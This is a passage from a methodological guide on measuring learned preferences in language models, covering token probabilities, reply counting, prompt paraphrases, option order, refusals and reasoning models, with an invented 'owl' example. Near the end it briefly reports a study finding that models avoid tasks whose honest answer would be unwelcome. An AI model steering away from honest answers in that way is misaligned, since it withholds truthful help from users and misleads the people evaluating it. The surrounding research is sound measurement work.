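Ahnert and colleagues work around the problem differently, by restricting the model's vocabulary to the options so that each one gets a probability. As explained in the previous section, these probabilities show only how the options compare with one another, and the answer mass is lost.

### Noise in repeated calls

Hosted models also return slightly different log-probabilities for the same request. The provider processes requests from many users in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect how the calculations are rounded. Repeated requests may also run on different hardware. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation, because it does not come from the random choice of tokens.

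Averaging over repeated calls reduces the noise. If single readings of a log-probability have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent readings has a standard error of s/√n. For example, if s were 0.05, averaging ten calls would give a standard error of about 0.016. Noise of this size hardly matters for a log-ratio of 2.71, but it could hide a log-ratio of 0.02.

Chauvin and colleagues showed how sensitive the averages can be. They sent the single letter "x" to each version of a model ten times and recorded the log-probabilities of possible first tokens in the reply. For each token, they averaged the log-probabilities within each version and calculated the absolute difference between the two averages. They then averaged these differences over all tokens. To test whether the result was larger than expected by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the readings between the two versions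 and recalculated it.

Chauvin and colleagues, in a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. The training examples were ordinary chatbot conversations with no connection to the letter "x". Across 290 altered versions of five models, the test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method that compared sampled replies did so 67% of the time and cost roughly a thousand times as much.

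The test was much weaker for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small add-on. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Many studies of learned preferences use LoRA, but they train for far more than one step.

Detecting a change also falls well short of measuring a preference, because the test responds to any difference between two versions, including new hardware or software, and does not show what the difference is.

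Chauvin and colleagues used the same test to monitor 189 hosted model endpoints every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced. If the owl team measured a hosted reference model in June and the fine-tuned model in September, an unannounced change in between could be mistaken for a learned preference. Alternating requests between the two models over the same few days makes this less likely.

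### When to count replies instead

If a provider returns no log-probabilities, the only option is to sample replies and count how many name the owl. Counting also works better when the answer has too many possible wordings to list, as with opinions on a disputed value.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. By then, the model may already have chosen an animal, so the probabilities reflect one piece of reasoning and not the model's overall tendency. To measure that tendency, the owl team would have to sample many pieces of reasoning and either average the probability of "owl" after each one or count the final answers.

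If a fraction p of n independent replies name the owl, the standard error of that fraction is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true rate lies within about two standard errors of the observed rate in roughly 95% of samples, as long as the count is not too small.

| Observed rate | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±1.4 points | ±0.4 points |
| 30% | ±4.6 points | ±1.4 points |

*One standard error, in percentage points.*

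To compare two models, the team calculates the standard error of the difference by taking the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 100 replies from each model, a 28-point rise from 2% to 30% has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the rise is clear. A rise from 2% to 4% is much harder to establish. The team would need about 580 replies from each model for the difference to equal two standard errors, and about 1,140 for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

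The counts also give a log-odds shift. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts, which are the replies that name the owl and those that do not, in each model. With 20 owls in 1,000 replies before fine-tuning and 300 in 1,000 afterwards, the shift is 3.04 with a standard error of

√(1/20 + 1/980 + 1/300 + 1/700) = 0.24

Most of this uncertainty comes from the count of 20 owl replies from the reference model, so sampling more replies from that model would improve the estimate the most.

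Neither formula works when the count is zero. If none of 100 replies names the owl, the first formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% range at about 3/n, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. The result is therefore consistent with both the reference model's rate of 2% and a rate of one in a million.

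## Varying the wording and the order of options

The standard error of a set of sampled replies measures only the noise in repeated answers to one prompt. From a million replies to "What is your favourite animal?", the owl team would know almost exactly how often the model names the owl when asked that question, but not how often it does so when asked "Which animal do you like best?" The team therefore needs a prompt set, a group of differently worded prompts that ask for the same preference.

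### What a single prompt measures

The log-odds of "owl" depend on both the model and the wording. For wording i, write them as

reference model: r + wᵢ

fine-tuned model: r + s + wᵢ + dᵢ

Here r is the reference model's average log-odds over all suitable wordings, and wᵢ is how much wording i raises or lowers the log-odds in both models. The team wants to know s, the average shift from fine-tuning. This shift may vary between wordings, and dᵢ is how much the shift on wording i differs from s.

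Subtracting the first line from the second gives s + dᵢ. Comparing the two models on the same prompt therefore removes wᵢ but leaves dᵢ, which we cannot separate from s with only one prompt. Over many prompts, the values of dᵢ tend to average out, and their spread shows how misleading a single prompt can be.

Collecting more replies to the same prompt does not help. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the wordings in a study as a random sample of those the researcher might have used. For N questions, V wordings and R replies to each combination, and leaving out the terms for temperature and choice of model, the variance of the average result is

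σ²(question)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(question × wording)/(N × V) + σ²(noise)/(N × V × R)

Only using more wordings can reduce the second term. A confidence interval that omits this term becomes too narrow as the number of questions grows. In Messing's simulations, such intervals contained the true value less often as questions were added.

### Writing and screening paraphrases

Researchers often have a language model write the paraphrases. Blumer and colleagues began with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and asked a model for ten new prompts with the same meaning. They did this five times to get 50 prompts, showing the model all the earlier ones so that it would not repeat them.

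Not all 50 paraphrases kept the original meaning. One was "which one would you put first?", and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that came first in the alphabet. Another used the phrase "a greater intrinsic value", which could just mean being larger when the items are numbers. A paraphrase that works for names may fail for numbers, so researchers need to check the prompts again for each topic.

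The owl team might screen its candidates like this:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Which animal do you like best?" | Keep | Same question in other words |
| "If you had to name a favourite animal, which would it be?" | Keep | Presses for an answer, but to the same question |
| "Which is the best animal?" | Drop | Asks for a verdict on animals in general |
| "Which animal would you put first?" | Drop | Could mean alphabetical order |
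| "Which animal would you choose to be?" | Drop | Someone who loves dogs might still choose to be an eagle |

The team should make these decisions before it sees any scores. Otherwise it may find reasons to drop the prompts that give unwelcome results.

A second model can do the first round of screening paraphrases. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, and a judge model checked them. Across 42 models, the average similarity between two replies was 0.821 when they answered the same prompt and 0.781 when they answered different paraphrases of it. The drop is small, but a similarity score for whole replies could easily miss a change from "owl" to "dog".

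Messing requires the variants to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this standard, an open question and a choice between lettered options are not paraphrases, so a study that uses both should report their results separately. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also checks the results, because an erratic pattern across paraphrases may mean some of them changed the question.

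If the team prefills the reply, it should vary the prefilled words as well as the question. These words come directly before the answer, and keeping them the same could make the model look less sensitive to wording than it is.

### Showing the options in both orders

When a prompt names the options, their order is part of its wording. Suppose that the fine-tuned model chooses the owl over the dog with a probability of 0.70 when the owl comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Write θ for the model's preference in log-odds and δ for the advantage of coming first:

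owl first: θ + δ = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

owl second: θ − δ = log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41

The average of the two is θ = 0.22, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.55. Half the difference is δ = 0.63, so in this invented case the order affects the choice more than the animal does. A team that always put the owl first would have reported 0.70.

The size and direction of the order effect are hard to predict. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political-science studies with language models, swapping the order changed the winner in about 9% of pairs in each of two studies, while repeating identical requests changed it in only 1.4%. The model tended to choose the second option in one study but showed almost no preference for either position in the other. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects, but one for GPT-5 mini reached 23 percentage points when the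 model had to answer yes or no.

Models can favour a particular position or a particular label letter. To deal with both problems, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents each pair of options in both orders equally often and draws the label letters at random. Testing every order is impractical when there are many options. *Stance Drift* (2026) shuffles the answer choices and compares the usual order of a survey scale with its reverse.

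Balancing the order removes the bias but does not recover all the information lost to it. If a model picks whichever option comes first, each option wins once and the pair counts as a tie, as it would for a model with no preference. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) notes that this pulls the scores of order-sensitive models towards 50%. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs when the order changed, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B hardly ever did.

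Token probabilities can show a preference even when counting winners gives a tie. Suppose the owl's probability is 0.99 when it is listed first and 0.02 when it is listed second. The owl wins once and loses once, but its average log-odds are 0.35, a slight lean towards the owl.

### Fifty prompts for one preference

Blumer and colleagues varied both the wording and the order of options on a large scale. They drew 200 numbers between 0 and 999, took 200 common first names from the 2020 US census, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent 200 city names, one of which was a duplicate. They then arranged the items of each kind in a random circle and paired neighbours, which gave 200 pairs with every item in exactly two pairs. They tested each model on every pair in both orders under all 50 prompts, making 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 comparisons per dataset.

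| Share of comparisons won by | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| The name more common among babies in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| The number shown first | 59% | 50% | 63% | 48% | 57% |
| The name shown first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |
| The city shown first | 51% | 47% | 51% | 39% | – |

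The preference for larger numbers is far from what chance would produce. When Blumer and colleagues ranked the numbers at random and let the higher-ranked one win, the larger number won 41, 48 and 55% of the time in three attempts.

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, but the order had almost no effect on its choices between cities. The order effect for names limits how strong Haiku's other preferences for names can look. To reach 82%, it must have chosen whichever name came first in both orders in at least 64% of the matched comparisons (the same pair and prompt in both orders), which makes each of those a tie. Even if the more popular name won all the rest, its win rate would be only 68%. The actual win rate was 65%, close to this maximum, so Haiku's preference for currently popular names may be no weaker than that of the other models.

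Some preferences also appeared with some wordings but not others. Blumer and colleagues calculated a separate win rate for each prompt and found that some prompts led a model to favour items with a certain feature, while others led it to favour items without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the option shown first when the prompt was phrased as a command. A prompt that produced a preference for the first name was also likely to produce one for the first city, so these differences were not just noise. They often had no obvious cause. For example, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was occasionally an outlier, although it seems to mean the same as the original question.

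Differences between prompts were larger than sampling noise in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were for Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance, and most of the rest was noise in single answers. Even a small share matters, because the noise averages out over thousands of comparisons and the effect of a single prompt does not. Where the prompts' share was largest, the standard deviation between prompts was about 10 percentage points.

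In an earlier version of the experiment, Blumer and colleagues also measured how many of a model's choices contradicted the best single ranking of the items. When the items were numbers, one-third of the choices contradicted it with the prompt "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and only 0.2% did with "which one would you put first?" The second prompt gave the most consistent results, but it had changed the question, so researchers should not select prompts by how consistent their results are.

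### Why the sample size is 200 and not 20,000

Blumer and colleagues use the number of unique pairs as the sample size in their significance tests. Each pair has up to 100 answers, but these are not independent. A model that prefers 812 to 47 will probably choose 812 under most prompts and in both orders.

For a win rate of 70%, treating all 20,000 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20,000), or 0.3 percentage points. Treating the 200 pairs as the sample gives a standard error of at most √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The preference for the larger number is clear either way, but a win rate of 52% would look highly significant with the first standard error and not significant with the second.

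The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about. A researcher who wants to know whether a preference for larger numbers would hold for other numbers, given the same 50 prompts, can count pairs. The owl team has one target animal and wants to know whether the result would hold for other prompts, so its sample size is the number of prompts. A study that varies both pairs and prompts needs a statistical model with a separate random effect for each. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes such a model and recommends corrections for small samples.

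### Does the model matter more than the wording?

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion, that the choice of model affects the results more than the prompt does. They gave nine open models a list of 300 US airports and asked each to write out the probability that a traveller would choose each destination. They compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69.

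| What changed | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama with 8 billion parameters to 405 billion | 0.50 |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters to 70 billion | 0.47 |
| Llama with 70 billion parameters to 405 billion | 0.36 |
| The traveller's age | 0.33 |
| A regional airport to a large hub | 0.31 |
| The traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Adding a description of the traveller | 0.13 |
| Summer to winter | 0.10 |

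The prompts in the lower five rows differ in information, so they are not paraphrases. A pensioner and a student may well want to fly to different places, and a model that changes its answer is responding to that difference. Huang and colleagues tested true paraphrases only in a smaller check with five versions of the prompt. Summary figures, such as the number of destinations and the highest probability, typically varied by 5 to 15% between versions. These figures can't be compared with the divergences in the table, because they would stay the same if the model swapped Denver for Orlando.

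The evidence that model choice has a larger effect than prompt changes is also weaker than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues point out that the confidence interval for the two larger Llama models overlaps with those for age and type of airport. The Llama figures are averages over 20 descriptions of travellers. In a single setting, the divergences between model sizes were 0.17 to 0.33 for Llama and 0.14 to 0.28 for the Qwen and Mistral families, about the same range as for the prompt changes.

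The two studies do not really conflict, because Blumer and colleagues compare wordings within one model and Huang and colleagues compare models with each other. How much of the variation comes from the wording depends on what else varies and on what the researcher measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and the model explained 41%. For the number of ideas in the same replies, the prompt explained 4% and the model 51%. Some of the prompts told the model to be creative, which may be why the prompt affected originality so much more than the number of ideas.

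Wording tends to matter less when a question has a correct answer. Messing found that accuracy on MMLU exam questions ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and that the prompts explained under 3% of the variance in the average.

The wording of a prompt can change how models rank, even when the models differ a great deal. *AlienBench* (2026) used six wordings of a prompt that asked models to imagine a living being from another planet. For each wording, it ranked the models by how much their creatures differed from life on Earth. The correlation between the rankings from any two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

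The owl team compares two versions of the same model, which probably differ much less than an 8-billion-parameter Llama and one fifty times its size. The wording will therefore probably matter more, relative to the difference between the models, than it did for Huang and colleagues. Their results are also a reason not to use a different model as the reference, because the difference between two models could be far larger than the effect of fine-tuning.

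### Preferences between tasks

*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller experiment that varied both the wording and the way the model had to respond. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks. Ten were tasks that Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4 liked most or least, such as writing a short poem or planning to sabotage nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

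Each comparison used five templates. In one response format, the model replied freely and a second model worked out which task it had chosen, if any. In the other, the software forced it to pick an option. The experiment turned the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that task i beats task j is

exp(ratingᵢ) / (exp(ratingᵢ) + exp(ratingⱼ))

The difference between two ratings is the log-odds of choosing one task over the other. "Do nothing" had a rating of zero, so a positive rating means the model tended to choose the task over doing nothing.

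Every task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, but the sizes often differed substantially. The tasks came from the two extremes of an earlier ranking, where the sign is easiest to reproduce. Some of the difference in size between formats arose because the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely. The error ranges came from resampling the replies, so they do not include variation from the choice of templates.

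The experiment also offered sequences of two tasks, using only the forced format. A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, though far from perfectly. For Haiku, "Do nothing" ranked below many single tasks but above sequences made of those tasks.

### An example with five prompts

The owl team writes five questions that pass its screening and prefills a matching opening for each reply, always ending in "the".

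| Opening of the reply | Reference model | Fine-tuned model | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My favourite animal is the" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.04 |
| "The animal I like best is the" | 0.03 | 0.22 | 2.21 |
| "If I had to name a favourite, it would be the" | 0.01 | 0.12 | 2.60 |
| "The animal I prefer to all others is the" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| "Of all animals, I am fondest of the" | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.23 |

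*Invented numbers.*

The mean shift is 2.38, and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.47. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.21. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 (from Student's t-distribution) instead of the usual 2 or so. The interval is therefore 2.38 ± 0.58, or 1.79 to 2.96 when calculated from unrounded values. The first prompt alone would have given 3.04, which is above this interval.

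The team runs the models itself, so recalculating the probabilities for the same five prompts would give practically the same numbers, and an interval for those repeated measurements would have almost no width. The wider interval applies to prompts of this kind in general. With 20 prompts and the same spread, the wider interval would narrow to about ±0.22, but only if the extra prompts were more than trivial rewrites of the first five.

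One bad prompt can hide the effect. Suppose the team had skipped the screening and used "The animal I would put first is the" in place of the fifth opening. If the fine-tuned model treated this as a request for alphabetical order, the probability of "owl" might fall from 0.02 to 0.001, a shift of −3.01. The mean would then drop to 1.33, and the interval would become −1.74 to 4.39, which includes zero even though the other four prompts all show a large rise.

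A bad prompt can also create an apparent effect. For example, a model fine-tuned on folk tales about wise owls might show shifts of 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on the first four prompts. On a fifth, "The animal I most admire for its wisdom is the", the probability of "owl" rises from 0.02 to 0.50, a shift of 3.89. The mean shift is then 0.80, which would suggest that the odds of naming the owl had more than doubled. Reporting the interval or the median would reveal the problem, because the interval (−1.35 to 2.95) includes zero and the median is only 0.1.

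The team should publish the result for every prompt and should not drop one just because its score is unusual. If the team finds a faulty prompt after seeing the scores, it can give the results with and without that prompt and explain what was wrong with the wording.

When researchers count replies instead of reading probabilities, some of the variation between prompts is sampling noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates this noise from the effect of the prompt by asking each question ten times with one prompt, then asking it with 30 variants at a temperature of zero.

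### When a preference appears under only some wordings

If a preference for owls appears under three prompts out of ten, the average alone is hard to interpret. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests reporting a model's average accuracy across wordings, along with how often it is right under every wording and under at least one. The owl team could likewise report how many prompts showed a clear rise, a clear fall or little change in the preference.

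Researchers should then reread the prompts on which the owl's probability rose. If these prompts share a second meaning, such as wisdom, the model has learned an association with owls rather than a preference for them. If the rises and falls follow no pattern, the data do not support a general preference, even when the mean change is positive. By comparison, some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferences in the study by Blumer and colleagues held under nearly all 50 prompts. The model favoured city names from mythology and disfavoured those based on medieval trades.

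A strong preference can also depend on a condition. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had GPT-4o match the names of AI models with positive and negative words. It favoured GPT over Claude in 90% of its matches on the public website, but in only 51%, no better than chance, through the API. They suspected that the results differed because the website's system prompt identified the model and their API requests did not. When they added a line to the system prompt saying that the model was ChatGPT, the API figure rose to 91%. When the line said that it was Claude, the figure fell to 0.4%.

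An average over these conditions would have suggested little or no preference, even though the model favoured whichever name it had been given. Lehr and colleagues found the condition by changing only one line. If the owl team suspects that its model favours owls only when a question addresses it as "you", the team can test this the same way, with new pairs of prompts that differ only in that word. The team can't confirm the idea with the prompts that suggested it, because with enough prompts some pattern will appear by chance.

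## Comparing token probabilities with the model's written answers

Someone who asks a chat model for its favourite animal sees a written reply, not the next-token probabilities. If "owl" has the highest probability but the answer in most replies is "dog", the researcher has to find out why before reporting either result.

One possible cause is that the reply opens with a preamble instead of the answer. The model may also refuse to give an opinion, or discuss several animals before choosing one that was not the most probable at the start.

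### First tokens and written answers in older chat models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the mismatch between first-token and written answers in six chat models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families. They asked each model 414 opinion questions from American surveys, ten times each, with lettered options in different orders. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability. For the written answer, they let the model reply freely and used a classifier, a fine-tuned language model, to match the reply to an option or mark it as a refusal.

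The answer given by token probabilities differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time in the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters and 13.3% of the time in the one with 70 billion. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, since the smaller model refused to answer about half of the questions, but many also occurred in replies that gave an answer.

Telling the model to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch, but showing it an example of the format often increased it. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the 70-billion-parameter model's first-token choice was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were more evenly spread. Similarly, giving "owl" as an example of a one-word answer in the owl experiment could create the preference that the experiment is meant to measure.

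Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, ran a similar comparison on exam questions, where they could check which answer was correct. Gemma-7B's first-token answer differed from its written answer 56.8% of the time. Its first-token answers were right on 30.2% of the questions and its written answers on 50.8%. Mistral-7B's answers differed only 10.2% of the time, and the two kinds were almost equally accurate (53.2% and 53.6%). Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered, except in Mistral-7B, where both were equally stable.

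Gemma-7B usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading its third token. This made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. Reading a fixed position probably cannot solve the problem completely, because some replies begin differently.

These mismatch rates come from old models, and larger models had lower rates. The causes of mismatch can still occur in any chat model, so the owl team should read some of its own model's replies before relying on the first token.

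### Refusals can also distort a count

The smallest Llama-2 model refused every exam question in one subject, moral scenarios. First-token probabilities still yield an option for such questions, although a user would never receive that answer.

Counting replies can also mislead when fine-tuning changes how often the model declines to answer. In an invented example, the owl team's reference model declines to name a favourite animal in 60% of its replies and names the owl in 5% of the rest, which is 2% of all replies. Fine-tuning then lowers the refusal rate to 20% without changing the choice of animals, so the owl appears in 4% of all replies. The count has doubled even though the owl's share of the answers is still 5% and the model has not learned to prefer owls. The team should therefore report the refusal rate separately and calculate the owl's share among the replies that name an animal.

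### Eight ways to get an answer

Several methods fall between reading the first token and classifying a free reply. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight of them in 32 million simulated survey responses from ten open models. Each model received a description of a person and predicted that person's vote or opinion. The researchers presented the options in four formats, written out in full or with letters, each in the original or reverse order.

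They then measured how well a model's answers agreed across the four formats, using Fleiss's kappa. It has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two sets of answers.

| Method | 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same after the prefix "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First token restricted to the options | 0.15 | 0.53 |
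| Model writes a probability for every option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Model writes its reasoning, then picks an option | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Open answer, which the model then turns into probabilities | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Restricted choice | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Open answer, which the model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In the restricted-choice method, the model fills in a short structured form that accepts only the listed options. In the larger models, this gave much better agreement than restricting the first token, although both methods exclude any unlisted answer. The position and format of the answer therefore seem to matter as well as the restriction.

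The answer prefix helped little, even though prefilling had improved accuracy on many of the exam benchmarks described earlier. It also improved the match with real survey responses only slightly. On the three voting surveys, the prefix raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by 0.01 to 0.07 compared with first-token probabilities, while restricted choice raised it by 0.15 to 0.24.

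Ahnert and colleagues recommend against token probabilities for simulating surveys, but unlike the owl team, they asked models to predict other people's answers and did not measure the models' own preferences. They note that their results may not apply to other uses. Kappa compares only the winning option in each format, so, like an answer's rank, it can miss a large change in probability.

### Training models towards one side of a value

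Dierking and colleagues compared token probabilities with written answers in models that they had fine-tuned to favour one side of a disagreement. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The two options represent opposite sides of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism, or comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for clear structure.

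They used supervised fine-tuning to train twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one for each side of each dimension. The training data contained only multiple-choice questions, and they left out all questions about work and family to test whether the preference would spread to new topics.

They tested three abilities:

- Default behaviour is how the model answers a neutral question that does not mention either side.
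- Steerability is whether the model follows an instruction to answer according to a particular side. A multiple-choice question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
- Recognition is whether the model can tell which option expresses a side described in the prompt. Again, it must succeed for both sides.

For multiple-choice questions, they read the first-token probabilities of "A" and "B" and averaged each option's probability over both orderings of the options. For free-form answers, they removed the options and had a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rate the reply from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

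| Llama-3.1, average of twelve copies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Free-form: default rating, where 7 is the trained side | 4.00 | 6.09 |
| Multiple choice: steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% |
| Free-form: rating when told to take the other side, where 7 is the other side | 6.28 | 5.12 |
| Multiple choice: recognised questions | 76% | 11% |

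The default values start at the midpoint because every dimension has one copy trained in each direction. By the end, the trained side dominated in both formats, even though the models were never trained on free-form answers. The effect was just as strong for work and family. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning changed more than a habit of choosing certain letters.

Measured steerability differed between the formats. After 1,314 training steps, the copies of Llama-3.1 picked the trained option on almost every question, even when told to take the other side. When given the same instruction but no options to choose from, they wrote answers with an average rating of 4.89, still slightly on the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form answers, from a smaller sample, also stayed steerable for most of the training.

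Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A multiple-choice question counts only if the model succeeds in both directions, while an average rating gives credit for an answer that shows only a weak preference. The training format may also have contributed, since the models were trained to pick an option but not to argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues also checked the answer mass, which is the combined probability of the letters "A" and "B". Before training, it was 0.91 to 0.95. After training, it fell almost to zero in three of the twelve copies, so for those copies, comparing the two letters' probabilities meant comparing replies that they hardly ever gave. The six copies with an answer mass of at least 0.80 showed the same loss of steerability, so low answer mass does not explain the result.

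The problem was worse in a separate experiment with reinforcement learning. At a β of 10, the average mass was 0.13. The trained side won on 56.7% of the questions across all twelve copies, but on only 1.3% in the single copy with a mass above one-half. Taken alone, the 56.7% looks like a slight learned preference, but the probabilities behind it are too small to support that conclusion.

### What a default preference does not show

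A model that always favours one side by default may still be able to take the other. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the trained side dominated the default answers at every training strength, but more than 80% of the questions were still steerable at the weakest setting and less than 25% at the strongest. Measuring only default behaviour would have shown almost no difference between these models.

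A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which option the instruction calls for, or because it can tell but picks the trained option anyway. In most of the failures, the model also failed to recognize which option the instruction called for. Further training of the fully trained copies of Llama-3.1 on recognition questions alone raised recognition to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of the questions.

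This shows that a model can have a strong default and still be able to express alternatives. It does not prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording and practice on one may have helped with the other. Each setting also had only one training run.

Low steerability may also predate the fine-tuning. On political survey questions, Llama-3.1 took the position of very liberal Democrats 82% of the time before the fine-tuning, and only 46% of the questions were steerable. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned model might attribute all of its political lean and low steerability to the fine-tuning.

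The owl team can test steerability by adding "Answer as someone who loves dogs" to its question. If "dog" becomes very probable in both models, the fine-tuned model can still give that answer when prompted, however often it names the owl by default.

### Where to read a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a long text in which it works through the question, and gives its answer afterwards. Its first token only begins the reasoning. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) separates the two parts at the marker that ends the reasoning, and defines the probability of an answer by adding up all the ways of reaching it:

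P(a | x) = sum over reasoning texts z of P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

Averaging over sampled reasoning texts, as suggested in the section on scores, gives an estimate of this sum.

Researchers can also read the answer probabilities before the model finishes reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a sequence of answer distributions, p₀, p₁, …, p_K, with one taken before the reasoning starts and one after each step. *STEP* (2026) gets such a reading by cutting the reasoning off and adding the words "Final Answer:". *Learning When to Sample* (2026) scores every option after each sentence and corrects for the options' length.

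Both *STEP* and *Learning When to Sample* use these readings to predict whether the model's answer will be correct, but the readings could also show when a preference appears. If "owl" is already more probable at p₀ than in the reference model, the preference does not depend on the reasoning, whereas if the difference appears only later, the reasoning produces it. These early readings are a form of prefilling, so they show what the model would answer if interrupted, which may differ from what it goes on to write.

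A reading taken after the reasoning can hide a preference in the same way that "the" does. Suppose the owl team's models are reasoning models:

| | Reference model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning texts that settle on the owl | 1.6% | 31.2% |
| Probability of "owl" after such a text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "owl" after any other text | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Overall probability of "owl" | 0.02 | 0.30 |

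*Invented numbers.*

If the team gave both models the same reasoning text and compared their answers, it would find no difference. The preference affects only which reasoning a model writes, so each model has to write its own.

Reading the probabilities adds little precision here. With 100 reasoning texts from the fine-tuned model, the average probability of "owl" has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 from counting the final answers. Most of the uncertainty comes from variation between reasoning texts, so the team would gain more precision by sampling more of them. Probabilities help more when the reasoning doesn't already determine the answer.

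### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between what people say they prefer (stated preferences) and what their choices show (revealed preferences). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they express in answers to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. The owl team has so far measured a stated preference, whether it reads probabilities or counts replies, because every prompt is a question about the model's favourite animal.

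Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a choice in a hypothetical scenario does not reveal a preference either, because the choice has no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the odds were about six to one against such a question when the two tasks were otherwise alike. By the same conversion, the owl's log-odds shift of 3.04 is about 530 Elo points.

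The model writes its choice before it does any work, so the work can influence the choice only through the model's expectation of having to do it. The method still tests which task the model takes on when given both, which a question about favourites does not.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the two kinds of preference in medical decisions. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have an illness and, separately, whether it would diagnose the illness. From the answers, they worked out how much worse the model treats a missed illness than a false alarm. In a simplified version, a model that minimises expected cost diagnoses the illness when

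p × cost of a missed illness > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

where p is the probability of illness. A model that makes the diagnosis whenever p is above 0.2 therefore treats a missed illness as four times as costly, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the same model states that a missed illness is ten times as costly, it should make the diagnosis at any probability above about 0.09, and its statement does not match its decisions.

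Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. All of the models had difficulty describing the costs implied by their own decisions. The costs inferred from those decisions predicted the models' behaviour substantially better than the stated costs did.

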